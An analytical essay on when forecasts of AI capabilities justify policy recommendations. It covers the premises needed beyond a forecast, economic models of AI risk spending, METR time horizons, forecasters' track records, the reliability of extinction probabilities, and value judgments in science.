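# When forecasts of AI capabilities do and do not justify policy recommendations

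## What has to be added to a forecast before it supports a policy?

People who build and study artificial intelligence often publish *capability forecasts*, which are claims, usually with a date or a probability attached, about what AI systems will be able to do. Many of them also make *policy recommendations*, which are claims that a government, a company or a public body ought to do something. They have called for a pause in AI development, legal limits on the computation used to train a model, and help for workers whose jobs AI may take. The forecast and the recommendation tend to appear together, in an open letter or an interview, without an explanation of how one supports the other.

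Suppose a researcher predicts that by 2030 AI models will be able to guide a person with no training in biology through making a dangerous virus, and concludes that governments should require a licence for training any very large model. Someone could consistently accept the prediction and reject the licensing requirement. They might think that most beginners fail at laboratory work even with good instructions, that the people to worry about would ignore a licensing law, or that the law would prevent the development of too many medicines.

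The philosopher David Hume gave the classic statement of this problem in 1740. At the end of *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he remarks that writers on morals make claims about what is, then shift without notice to claims about what ought to be. Hume asks "that a reason should be given" for deriving "ought" claims from claims so unlike them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, the dominant twentieth-century reading turned this into a thesis of logic, that no set of purely factual premises entails a conclusion about what is good or what anyone ought to do. The philosopher R. M. Hare called this thesis "Hume's Law". Other interpreters find a more modest point in the passage. They take Hume to mean that people first acquire the ideas of virtue and vice through feelings of approval and disapproval,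 and that anyone who already has those ideas may draw moral conclusions from facts, as Hume often did.

A policy argument needs an evaluation on either reading, whether as a stated premise or as an attitude the reasoner holds. A listener may ask what that evaluation is and whether to share it, so the choice between these readings matters less for policy arguments than one might expect.

Hume's point still allows a forecast to support advice, provided the missing premises are supplied. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, an essay on weather forecasting, use the example of a commuter wondering whether to take an umbrella. "Rain is likely, so take one" is good advice because everybody silently supplies the rest: people who walk in the rain get wet, they dislike it, an umbrella keeps most of the water off, and carrying one is little trouble. Palmer and Richardson also quote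 the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who held that "forecasts possess no intrinsic value" and gain their value by influencing decisions. Someone arguing for an AI licensing law can't count on the audience to fill in the corresponding premises, so they have to write them out.

### The missing premises

The *impact premise* is the claim that a given capability will produce a given effect in the world. Supporting it requires knowledge of the place where the effect would happen, such as a virology laboratory, a hospital or a labour market, which AI researchers often lack. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, separates three events that forecasters tend to treat as one: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; it spreads into widely used products; and it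 begins to have measurable effects on productivity, jobs or security. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity gains appeared across manufacturing. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming the same lag for AI, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch.

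A forecast about test scores needs a further step before it predicts even the first of those events. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a model that scores 90% on a programming benchmark, which does not by itself imply that the model can build working software.

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records on other subjects to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The difference between those figures is an impact premise, an estimate of how much a capability would change the risk. Most participants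 expected no model to match the virologists on that test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

Those experts expected the capability to arrive years later than it did, but a later group of forecasters overestimated how much AI would help beginners in the laboratory. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a randomised trial in which the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Some novices had only the internet, while others also had AI models. The median forecaster predicted that 12% of the first group and 27% of the second would complete all three tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Virologists,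 who knew the work best, overestimated the most. The trial shows how wrong informed people can be about an impact premise, but it leaves open what novices could do with today's models, since much stronger ones have come out since the summer 2025 models it used.

The *value premise* is a judgment of how good or bad the outcomes and the remedy are, and for whom. Facts such as who would bear the costs of a licence can inform this judgment, but weighing the benefits and harms is an ethical matter, and a government also needs to know what the people affected care about. Some value premises are so routine that they look like data. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), for example, the economist Charles Jones relies on the figure of roughly $10 million per life that American agencies use when they write safety rules. "Existential risk" here means the risk of human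 extinction or a comparable permanent loss.

A policy also needs an *effectiveness premise*, the claim that the proposed action would change the outcome. Supporting that claim takes knowledge of law, enforcement and how similar measures have fared, and forecasts rarely address it. As Sarma and colleagues point out, knowing that an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help an official judge whether a particular action would change that chance. The Forecasting Research Institute did ask experts about the effect of specific measures. Their median estimate of the yearly epidemic risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also guarded their models against users who try to get round the safety rules and the law made DNA suppliers screen customers and orders. The lower estimate assumes that companies and suppliers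 would carry out the measures. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), predictions and scenarios about AI already exist, but nothing turns them into a list of what a government must be able to do, such as verify a claim or compel a company to act.

A *decision rule* is a principle for choosing when the outcomes are uncertain. One rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Another is to avoid the worst case. Decision theory can show what each rule commits a person to, but the choice between them also depends on how much risk a person, or a public, is willing to bear.

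Finally, somebody must have the authority to decide, which is a matter of law and political theory. *Longtermism's Limited Role*, by Shulman and Thornley, discusses an argument that fails this requirement. Longtermists hold that the welfare of future generations matters enormously, and one of their arguments implies that people now alive should make extreme sacrifices to lower the chance of an existential catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley conclude that democratic governments cannot use that argument to guide policy. They recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which they think already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. A researcher may also have *standing*, a claim to be heeded, on the forecast but no special standing on the rest of the case for a policy.

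### A worked example

An invented example shows how the premises combine. Suppose a dangerous capability has an 80% chance of arriving, and a certain harm has a 10% chance of following if it does and no chance otherwise. The risk of harm is then 80% of 10%, or 8%. A proposed policy that would halve this risk would reduce it by 4 percentage points.

Someone who maximises expected value should back the policy if 4% of the harm outweighs the policy's cost, so the harm must be more than 25 times as bad as the policy is costly. In general, this break-even figure is 1 divided by the product of the probability of the capability, the probability of harm given the capability, and the share of the risk that the policy removes. In the table, one premise changes at a time and the others keep their starting values.

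| Premise changed | Risk without the policy | Risk with the policy | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 4% | 25 |
| Forecast: the capability is certain to arrive | 10% | 5% | 20 |
| Impact: harm follows in 5% of cases instead of 10% | 4% | 2% | 50 |
| Effectiveness: the policy barely works | 8% | 7% | 100 |

Complete certainty about the forecast would lower the break-even ratio of harm to cost only from 25 to 20. Years of work on better forecasting could, at best, persuade the few people who think the harm is between 20 and 25 times as bad as the cost. Doubts about the impact or the remedy change the ratio much more.

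This is partly because the forecast started at 80%, which leaves little room to rise. The three numbers multiply, so halving any one of them doubles the break-even, and a fall in the forecast from 80% to 40% would raise it as much as the weaker impact premise in the table does. If the forecast had started at 8%, the break-even would have been 250, and learning that the capability was certain would have lowered it to 20. In that case, the forecast would have been the premise to work on. A better forecast may therefore settle less than the other premises do, depending on which number is still most in doubt.

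People who agree on every probability can still disagree about a policy because their values differ. Suppose one official thinks the harm is 30 times as bad as the policy is costly, and another thinks it is 15 times as bad. The first should support the policy, but the second should oppose it even if the capability were certain. Sarma and colleagues write that "two decisionmakers who accept identical forecasts may reach different conclusions." Decisionmakers differ in their values, objectives, available options, constraints and tolerance for risk. Forecasts still matter a good deal. In war games that RAND researchers ran in 2024, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined human-level AI and how much lead time they thought they had.

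The decision rule can also change the answer, sometimes in a way its supporters would not expect. Someone who cares only about avoiding the worst case would adopt a policy that removed the risk entirely whenever the harm was worse than the policy's cost, whether the risk was 8% or one in a million. But the policy in the example only halves the risk. The worst case under the policy is paying for it and suffering the harm anyway, which is worse than suffering the harm alone, so a worst-case rule rejects the policy.

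Economists have built models of the same kind for AI. Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction from AI, arising once, about ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's national income would remove half of the removable part. Jones derives a test in which some spending is justified if the product of two factors is above 1. The first factor is the yearly effectiveness of spending times the ten years available, or 5. The second is the value of the lives that the removable risk threatens, which is 0.6 of a year's income. The product is 3, and the best amount to spend is 15.8% of national income a year. If the risk were 0.1%, the product would be 0.3. If the risk stayed at 1% and spending were five times less effective, the product would be 0.6. In both cases, the best amount would be nothing.

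Jones also ran the model 10 million times, drawing the uncertain quantities at random from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of national income, and in 33% of the runs it was zero. Both figures depend on the ranges Jones chose, so the 33% doesn't estimate the chance that spending is a mistake. Still, a person could accept a risk within Jones's range and not know whether to spend a tenth of national income or nothing.

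*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) presents an earlier model of how long to keep running an AI that raises incomes by 10% a year and carries a fixed yearly chance of killing everyone. The model compares the extra growth with the yearly risk times the value of a year of life, which for the average American is about six times yearly consumption. At a yearly risk of 1%, the loss is 6% against a gain of 10%, so society should keep going until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption. When that happens depends on a value premise about how quickly extra consumption loses its worth as people get richer. On one common assumption, it takes 40 years and a 55-fold rise in consumption, with a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. If extra consumption loses its worth faster, the stopping point comes after four and a half years, with a total risk of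 4%.

Up to this point, the value premise alone has determined the recommendation. But if the yearly risk doubles to 2%, the loss becomes 12% against the same gain of 10%, and the best choice under every value assumption Jones compares is never to run the AI. This risk figure combines a capability forecast with an impact premise. Jones describes both the 1% and the 2% as "completely made up" and adds that the real uncertainty about the risk surely covers both.

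## How far can forecasts of AI capabilities be trusted?

Jones could assume a yearly risk of 1% without evidence, because the model only had to show what would follow from it. A government that wants to act on such a figure needs reasons to believe it, including a forecast of what AI models will be able to do. Forecasters use different methods, and some of their forecasts are much easier to check than others.

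### What the forecasts measure

Some forecasters start from *compute*, the amount of computation used to train a model. For the leading models, it has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, according to Sarma and colleagues. Researchers have also found *scaling laws*, regular patterns in which each doubling of compute or data cuts a model's error rate by about the same fraction. It is unclear how this error, which training minimises, relates to useful skills.

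To forecast a date for human-level AI from compute, a forecaster also has to estimate how much compute would be enough. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra based her estimate on the computing capacity of the human brain and arrived at a median date of about 2050. Estimates of that capacity differ by orders of magnitude, and modest changes in them can move the date by decades. Analysts who later used newer trends in similar models got a date of around 2030.

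METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced a measure closer to actual work in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's *50% time horizon* is the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. METR gave the same software tasks to models and to skilled people, who were paid extra for speed or success, and used the average time of the people's successful attempts as each task's length. A review of the work, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, reports horizons of two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and nearly two hours for its o3 (2025), with a doubling about every seven months. The pace has since picked up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025.

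The trend in METR's time horizons has held up better under scrutiny than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Multiplying the horizon by the same factor also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Estimates at the long end of the scale also rest on few tasks. Of the 228 tasks in the suite described in METR's *Time Horizon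 1.1* (2026), 31 would take a person eight hours or more.

A bigger worry is that the tasks are mostly pieces of software work whose results a computer can check. METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress on checkable tasks was still exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

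Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google released on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Work inside a company is messier than a test suite, and also more relevant to premises about AI's impact.

When there is no trend line to extend, forecasters ask people for their judgment. Katja Grace and colleagues have surveyed AI researchers on when machines will outperform humans. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of experts who answer new questions every month. In 2022 it also held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 domain experts and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, spent months trying to change one another's minds. Unlike a survey,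 a tournament can measure not only what people think but also, after some years, who was right.

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a detailed scenario of how AI might overtake its makers by the end of 2027. They presented it as one of many possible futures, but it is full of predictions specific enough for others to grade.

Sarma and colleagues rated the signals that people draw from all this. They gave a rating of "high" to trends in compute, to capital investment and to the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates. The continuation of scaling laws got "medium". Predictions of a specific date got "low", because nobody has a track record on an event that has never happened and because the dates swing with the assumptions. Forecasts of economic impact also got "low", since the disciplines involved don't agree and nobody knows how fast the technology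 will spread. (Forecasts of job losses belong to this group.)

A high rating means that a signal is consistent and independent, not that it predicts well. Compute gets its rating because people can count it, but having plenty of it doesn't guarantee capability. The rating for investment seems too high. The companies that spend the most also tend to make the boldest forecasts, and they may be spending for fear that a rival will get there first, so their spending is weak evidence for their predictions.

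### What counts as arrival

The median answers below show how far the date of "human-level AI" moves with the definition.

| Who answered | What has to happen | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | A commercial system outperforms all but the top tenth of professionals in every non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their desk tasks, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
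| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, early 2026 | The site's own criteria, which set a lower bar than many definitions | About 2033 |

Respondents to the 2023 Grace survey expected machines to beat people at every task 69 years before machines could do every job. This gap is hard to explain, because jobs are made up of tasks, and machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job. Sarma and colleagues attribute it partly to the time that economic deployment takes and partly to the wording of the questions. A year earlier, the answers to the same two questions were 2060 and 2164.

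A survey from 2023 is old for this field, but newer forecasts don't simply give earlier dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that human-level AI exists in the sense of the table's third row. If that happens, the experts' median year for it was 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes before 2039 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2065. Superforecasters gave 2047. Because the panel answered a different question from the 2023 survey, the table can't show whether AI researchers as a whole have changed their minds since then.

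The panel's answers also show how a forecast can be misreported. In 2025 the institute asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, pick "rapid progress" as the best description of events. The average answer was 23%, and the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate, and that 23% of colleagues would call it rapid, would also have answered 23%. Critics pointed out the problem in the online discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025), and the institute corrected its report. The original version had already spread, and the technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025) was among those who repeated it.

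### The track record

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had been answered by 2025. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%. One of the four was performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

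Experts disagreed widely about how far AI would get in mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less. According to Wladawsky-Berger, the panel's median was a 20% chance that AI would substantially help to solve "a highly complex mathematical problem" by 2030.

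The olympiad result alone proves little, since some unlikely events are to be expected. But forecasts of AI have tended to miss in the same direction, by underestimating progress. In spring 2026 the panel's median expert expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. It was already 3.1 hours in May, before the survey closed. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders expected it slightly too soon. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders promised within six months arrived in six to eighteen.

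Forecasters in the same tournament overestimated progress in green technology, so they do not underrate technology in general. The median expert expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend, and even their pooled forecasts showed no clear advantage over it. Extending the current trend may therefore predict next year's score on an AI benchmark as well as a panel of forecasters would.

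The forecasts in *AI 2027* and its updates have erred in both directions. At publication, the forecasters considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI, though their medians were somewhat later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure later raised to about 75%. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had moved his forecast to about 2030 by the end of 2025. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then brought his median for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimates slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

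The largest revision came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher", able to replace a company's whole human research staff, would probably arrive in 2027. In August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of that before 2029. Their main reason was an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. They calculated that AI alone accounted for a speed-up of 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large. Because of the new date and their view that companies are not on track to make such a system safe, they called for an urgent pause or slowdown.

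METR's estimate may be right, but METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. Some of the supporting evidence is developers' own reports of how much AI helps them, and such reports have been misleading before. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the 19% is out of date, but the trial is still a reason to prefer measurements to developers' impressions.

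A fixed date for AI progress is a poor basis for policy. Within 18 months, a well-informed team moved its forecast dates about three years later and then earlier again, with good reasons each time. The broad direction of forecasts has been steadier, and people who assumed in 2022 that AI would keep improving quickly have been largely right.

### Probabilities of extinction

A prediction about a benchmark eventually proves right or wrong. Some advocates of strict AI policy rely instead on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that these estimates are too unreliable to guide policy (*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, 2024). They begin with legitimacy, saying that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts their freedom, so whoever supplies the probability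 must be able to justify it to a sceptic.

An insurer can justify an estimate of a driver's accident risk by pointing to past accidents among similar drivers. Statisticians call such a set of similar cases a *reference class*, and human extinction through AI doesn't have one. Forecasters have tried substitutes, including animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor think these provide no evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Scientists can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact, even though nobody has seen one, from thousands of small impacts, physics and data from nuclear tests. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and politics.

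That leaves personal judgment, and forecasters disagree widely. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter said 0.25% or less. Participants argued for months and could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds.

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a government can't simply trust the forecaster with the best record. Suppose one forecaster reports the true probability of every event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. If the true probabilities of the events they forecast are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and even there the difference in average score is tiny compared with the effect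 of luck. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, which scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster came out ahead. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would take about a trillion.

These large numbers assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and about a hundred thousand questions would be enough under the logarithmic rule, or about a thousand if every question concerned an event with a true probability under 1%. Given enough time, an institute could collect a thousand such questions about floods, epidemics and industrial accidents. But it could not show that skill at forecasting those events carries over to AI, so this argument rests more on the missing reference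 class than on the number of questions needed.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule also pushes estimates up. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster does better to aim high. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to examine reasons the estimates might be too low, arguing that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom.

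Later evidence supports part of their case and weakens another. In the 2025 scoring, accuracy on short-run questions did not correlate with views on long-run risk, as they would expect. But they had also advised anyone who insisted on using the estimates to prefer the superforecasters'. Across all resolved questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and on AI the superforecasters did worse.

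Defenders of these probabilities reply that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts. Calling the risk "negligible" is a forecast, and different listeners take that word to mean very different things. Analysts estimate the risk of nuclear escalation although only one war has involved nuclear weapons. The defenders add that movement in an estimate is informative in itself. On Metaculus, the community's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while commentators were contradicting one another. Russia invaded on 24 February. Those forecasters could update every week on satellite photographs and troop movements, though, and it is much less clear what evidence forecasters of extinction could use in the same way.

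A stronger objection is to Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation that governments reject restrictions on AI development, which they call unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk". One reader commented that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor promise to defend the claim in a later essay. Without that defence the objection holds, because their argument that risk estimates are unreliable rules out confident reassurance as much as confident alarm. The objection doesn't affect their point about legitimacy, which concerns who has to justify what when nobody has a good estimate, a question that no improvement in forecasting would settle.

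Another reader raised a problem for both camps. Scientists can estimate the danger from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it. But AI exists only because people build it, and companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of developing a product. So it is unclear what "the risk if we do nothing" would mean, which makes it even harder to estimate how much a policy would change the risk.

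Conditional forecasts help a little. In mid-2026, for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely it was that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median estimate was 10% if AI progressed rapidly up to 2030 and 2% if it progressed slowly. These are still guesses, with all the faults that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, but they show how much the experts think the speed of progress matters.

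Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for milestones such as benchmark scores or economic effects. Such events are frequent enough for forecasters to build a track record, and lower-stakes policies, such as preparing for economic disruption, don't need a justification that every reasonable person accepts. But the outcomes in these forecasts are hard to define. Metaculus users once gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it nearly useless for policy, because the question defined parity by results in graduate exams.

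The median expert on a panel surveyed in 2026 gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count as such a restriction because the models had already been released.

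AI models have become good at this kind of forecasting. By July 2026, several were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. That should make milestone forecasts easier to produce and more plentiful, but forecasts of extinction would still lack a reference class.

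### Forecasts that change what they predict

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about technology can change what it predicts. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a steady rate. The American semiconductor industry later based its shared plans on "Moore's law", and companies, investors and governments spent accordingly. The law held for decades partly because people had agreed to keep up with it. Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every firm knew that it would fall behind if it left the curve.

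Sarma and colleagues expect optimistic forecasts of AI to speed up development by attracting money and talent, and think pessimistic ones may slow it. Published forecasts can also influence later ones. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that future forecasters will start from the tournament's published medians and adjust them only slightly, which would narrow the range of forecasts without any new evidence.

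Forecasts of danger are also hard to evaluate because they can lead people to prevent what was predicted. Lifland and Halstead's team gave a 2027 date for a superhuman AI researcher, assuming nobody deliberately slowed development, and in the same post urged companies and governments to slow it. If they did, and 2027 passed without such a researcher, the missed date would not show whether the forecast had been sound.

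## Where do value judgments enter?

Lifland and Halstead's team moved their forecast to 2027 mainly because of one estimate by METR, which METR itself thought could be far off. Waiting for better evidence might have left governments without a warning, but publishing at once might have alarmed them for nothing. Deciding which mistake would be worse requires a value judgment, even before any question of policy comes up.

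Other value judgments enter only after the forecast is finished, when someone decides how much the predicted dangers and benefits matter. Forecasters can reduce or disclose the value judgments in their own work, but they have no special authority to make the later ones.

### Values inside the forecast

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that doing science itself involves making ethical judgments. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses, and since no amount of evidence proves a hypothesis completely, accepting one means judging that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question. Someone checking that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison should demand far more certainty than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for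 defects. Philosophers call the risk of harm from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one *inductive risk*, a term from Carl Hempel.

Statisticians make a value judgment whenever they choose a significance level, because the data don't determine which level to use. At the common 5% level, they accept a one-in-twenty chance of finding an effect when there is none.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses, not accept or reject them, and leave the decisions to people who have to act. Suppose tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A physician who wants to inoculate children needs more certainty than a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys, so a single verdict on whether the batch is safe can't suit both. If the scientist gives them a probability instead, each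 can decide whether it is high enough.

Rudner anticipated the reply that scientists can avoid value judgments by reporting only probabilities. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%, and we can ask whether the evidence for that hypothesis is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses, but he considered the objection one of the strongest against this view of science.

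Most AI forecasters already follow Jeffrey's advice and publish probabilities, which removes a good part of the problem, but value judgments can still enter the work behind those probabilities. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, found value judgments at every stage of the research on dioxins, a group of pollutants. In a study published by Dow Chemical toxicologists in 1978, rats received dioxin for two years, and pathologists then looked for tumours on slides of their livers. Pathologists recounted the tumours on the same slides in 1980 and 1990 and got different numbers each time. The paper industry requested the 1990 count, and the seven experts who did it disagreed so much that they resorted to majority votes. Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation as a result of their count.

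A pathologist who calls every doubtful case a tumour may make dioxin look more dangerous than it is, which costs industry money, while one who calls every doubtful case harmless may put public health at risk. Officials can't correct for these decisions because they never hear about them. On Douglas's account, values help to settle how much evidence to demand but are never evidence themselves, so scientists may not count a tumour because they want stricter rules.

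The same problem arises in studies of AI. Active Site's trial had only about 76 novices in each group. If AI models had doubled the share who completed all three laboratory tasks, from 6% to 12%, a trial of that size would usually have failed to detect the difference at the 5% significance level. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad it would be to miss such a doubling.

*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) tries to keep scientific advice value-free by extending Jeffrey's idea beyond probabilities. Betz's reason is that elected institutions, rather than a few experts, should set a society's goals. Scientists who are unsure can give a range, repeat the analysis under several models and significance levels, say only that an outcome is possible, or admit that they don't know. Betz's example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's guidance to its authors, which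 distinguishes six states of knowledge, from a poorly understood process to a full probability distribution, and suggests what kind of statement suits each.

Douglas had already objected that a statement of uncertainty can itself be wrong, and that deciding it is accurate enough is a moral judgment. Betz answers that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as certain as the claim that plutonium is toxic or that coal burns. Officials take such facts for granted, and the remaining doubt does not affect their decisions.

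In answer to Betz, *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* argues that the IPCC still has to "translate" claims, which brings value judgments back in. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, also thinks that advisers can't avoid them, partly because of the form in which they must communicate their results. By contrast, John, in *Inductive risk and the contexts of communication*, holds that Rudner's argument doesn't apply to public communication, and that there are moral or political reasons to keep such values out of it.

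Most AI forecasts are public, and their readers include job seekers, investors and defence officials, for whom the same mistake has very different consequences. No single standard of proof could suit them all, which favours Jeffrey and John. But thorough hedging leaves more work to the reader. The claim "A quarter of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction at 12% or more" is about as certain as the toxicity of plutonium, but it describes the experts' opinions, and an official who wants to know about AI still has to decide how far to believe them. The official can choose how much risk to run, as Betz intends, but must also weigh the evidence, which the experts were better placed to do.

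### Definitions, success rates and averages

Forecasters make several value judgments before they publish a number, including what to forecast. The 2023 survey's dates for when machines will beat people at every task and when all labour will be automated are 69 years apart, and someone who publicises only one of them influences what governments prepare for. An employment ministry needs a definition that includes costs, because employers won't replace workers with a machine that is too expensive to run. A biosecurity agency can ignore most jobs and ask about a few laboratory skills. *Making Intelligence* (2022), a paper on ethical values in IQ tests and machine-learning benchmarks, uses the argument from inductive risk to challenge the idea that benchmarks are neutral, while insisting that empirical evidence is crucial. No definition is neutral between all its uses, but forecasters can say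 which use they chose it for.

The success rate at which a model counts as able to do a task depends even more clearly on the consequences of failure. METR reports time horizons at success rates of 50% and 80%. A criminal who can attack a computer system 20 times needs only a 10% chance of success per attempt to have an 88% chance of getting in at least once, if the attempts are independent. A hospital that let a model set drug doses unchecked might find 99% too low. Saying that models "can do" a task therefore adds a judgment of the kind Rudner described to the measured success rate. Publishing the success rate for every length of task would let readers choose their own thresholds.

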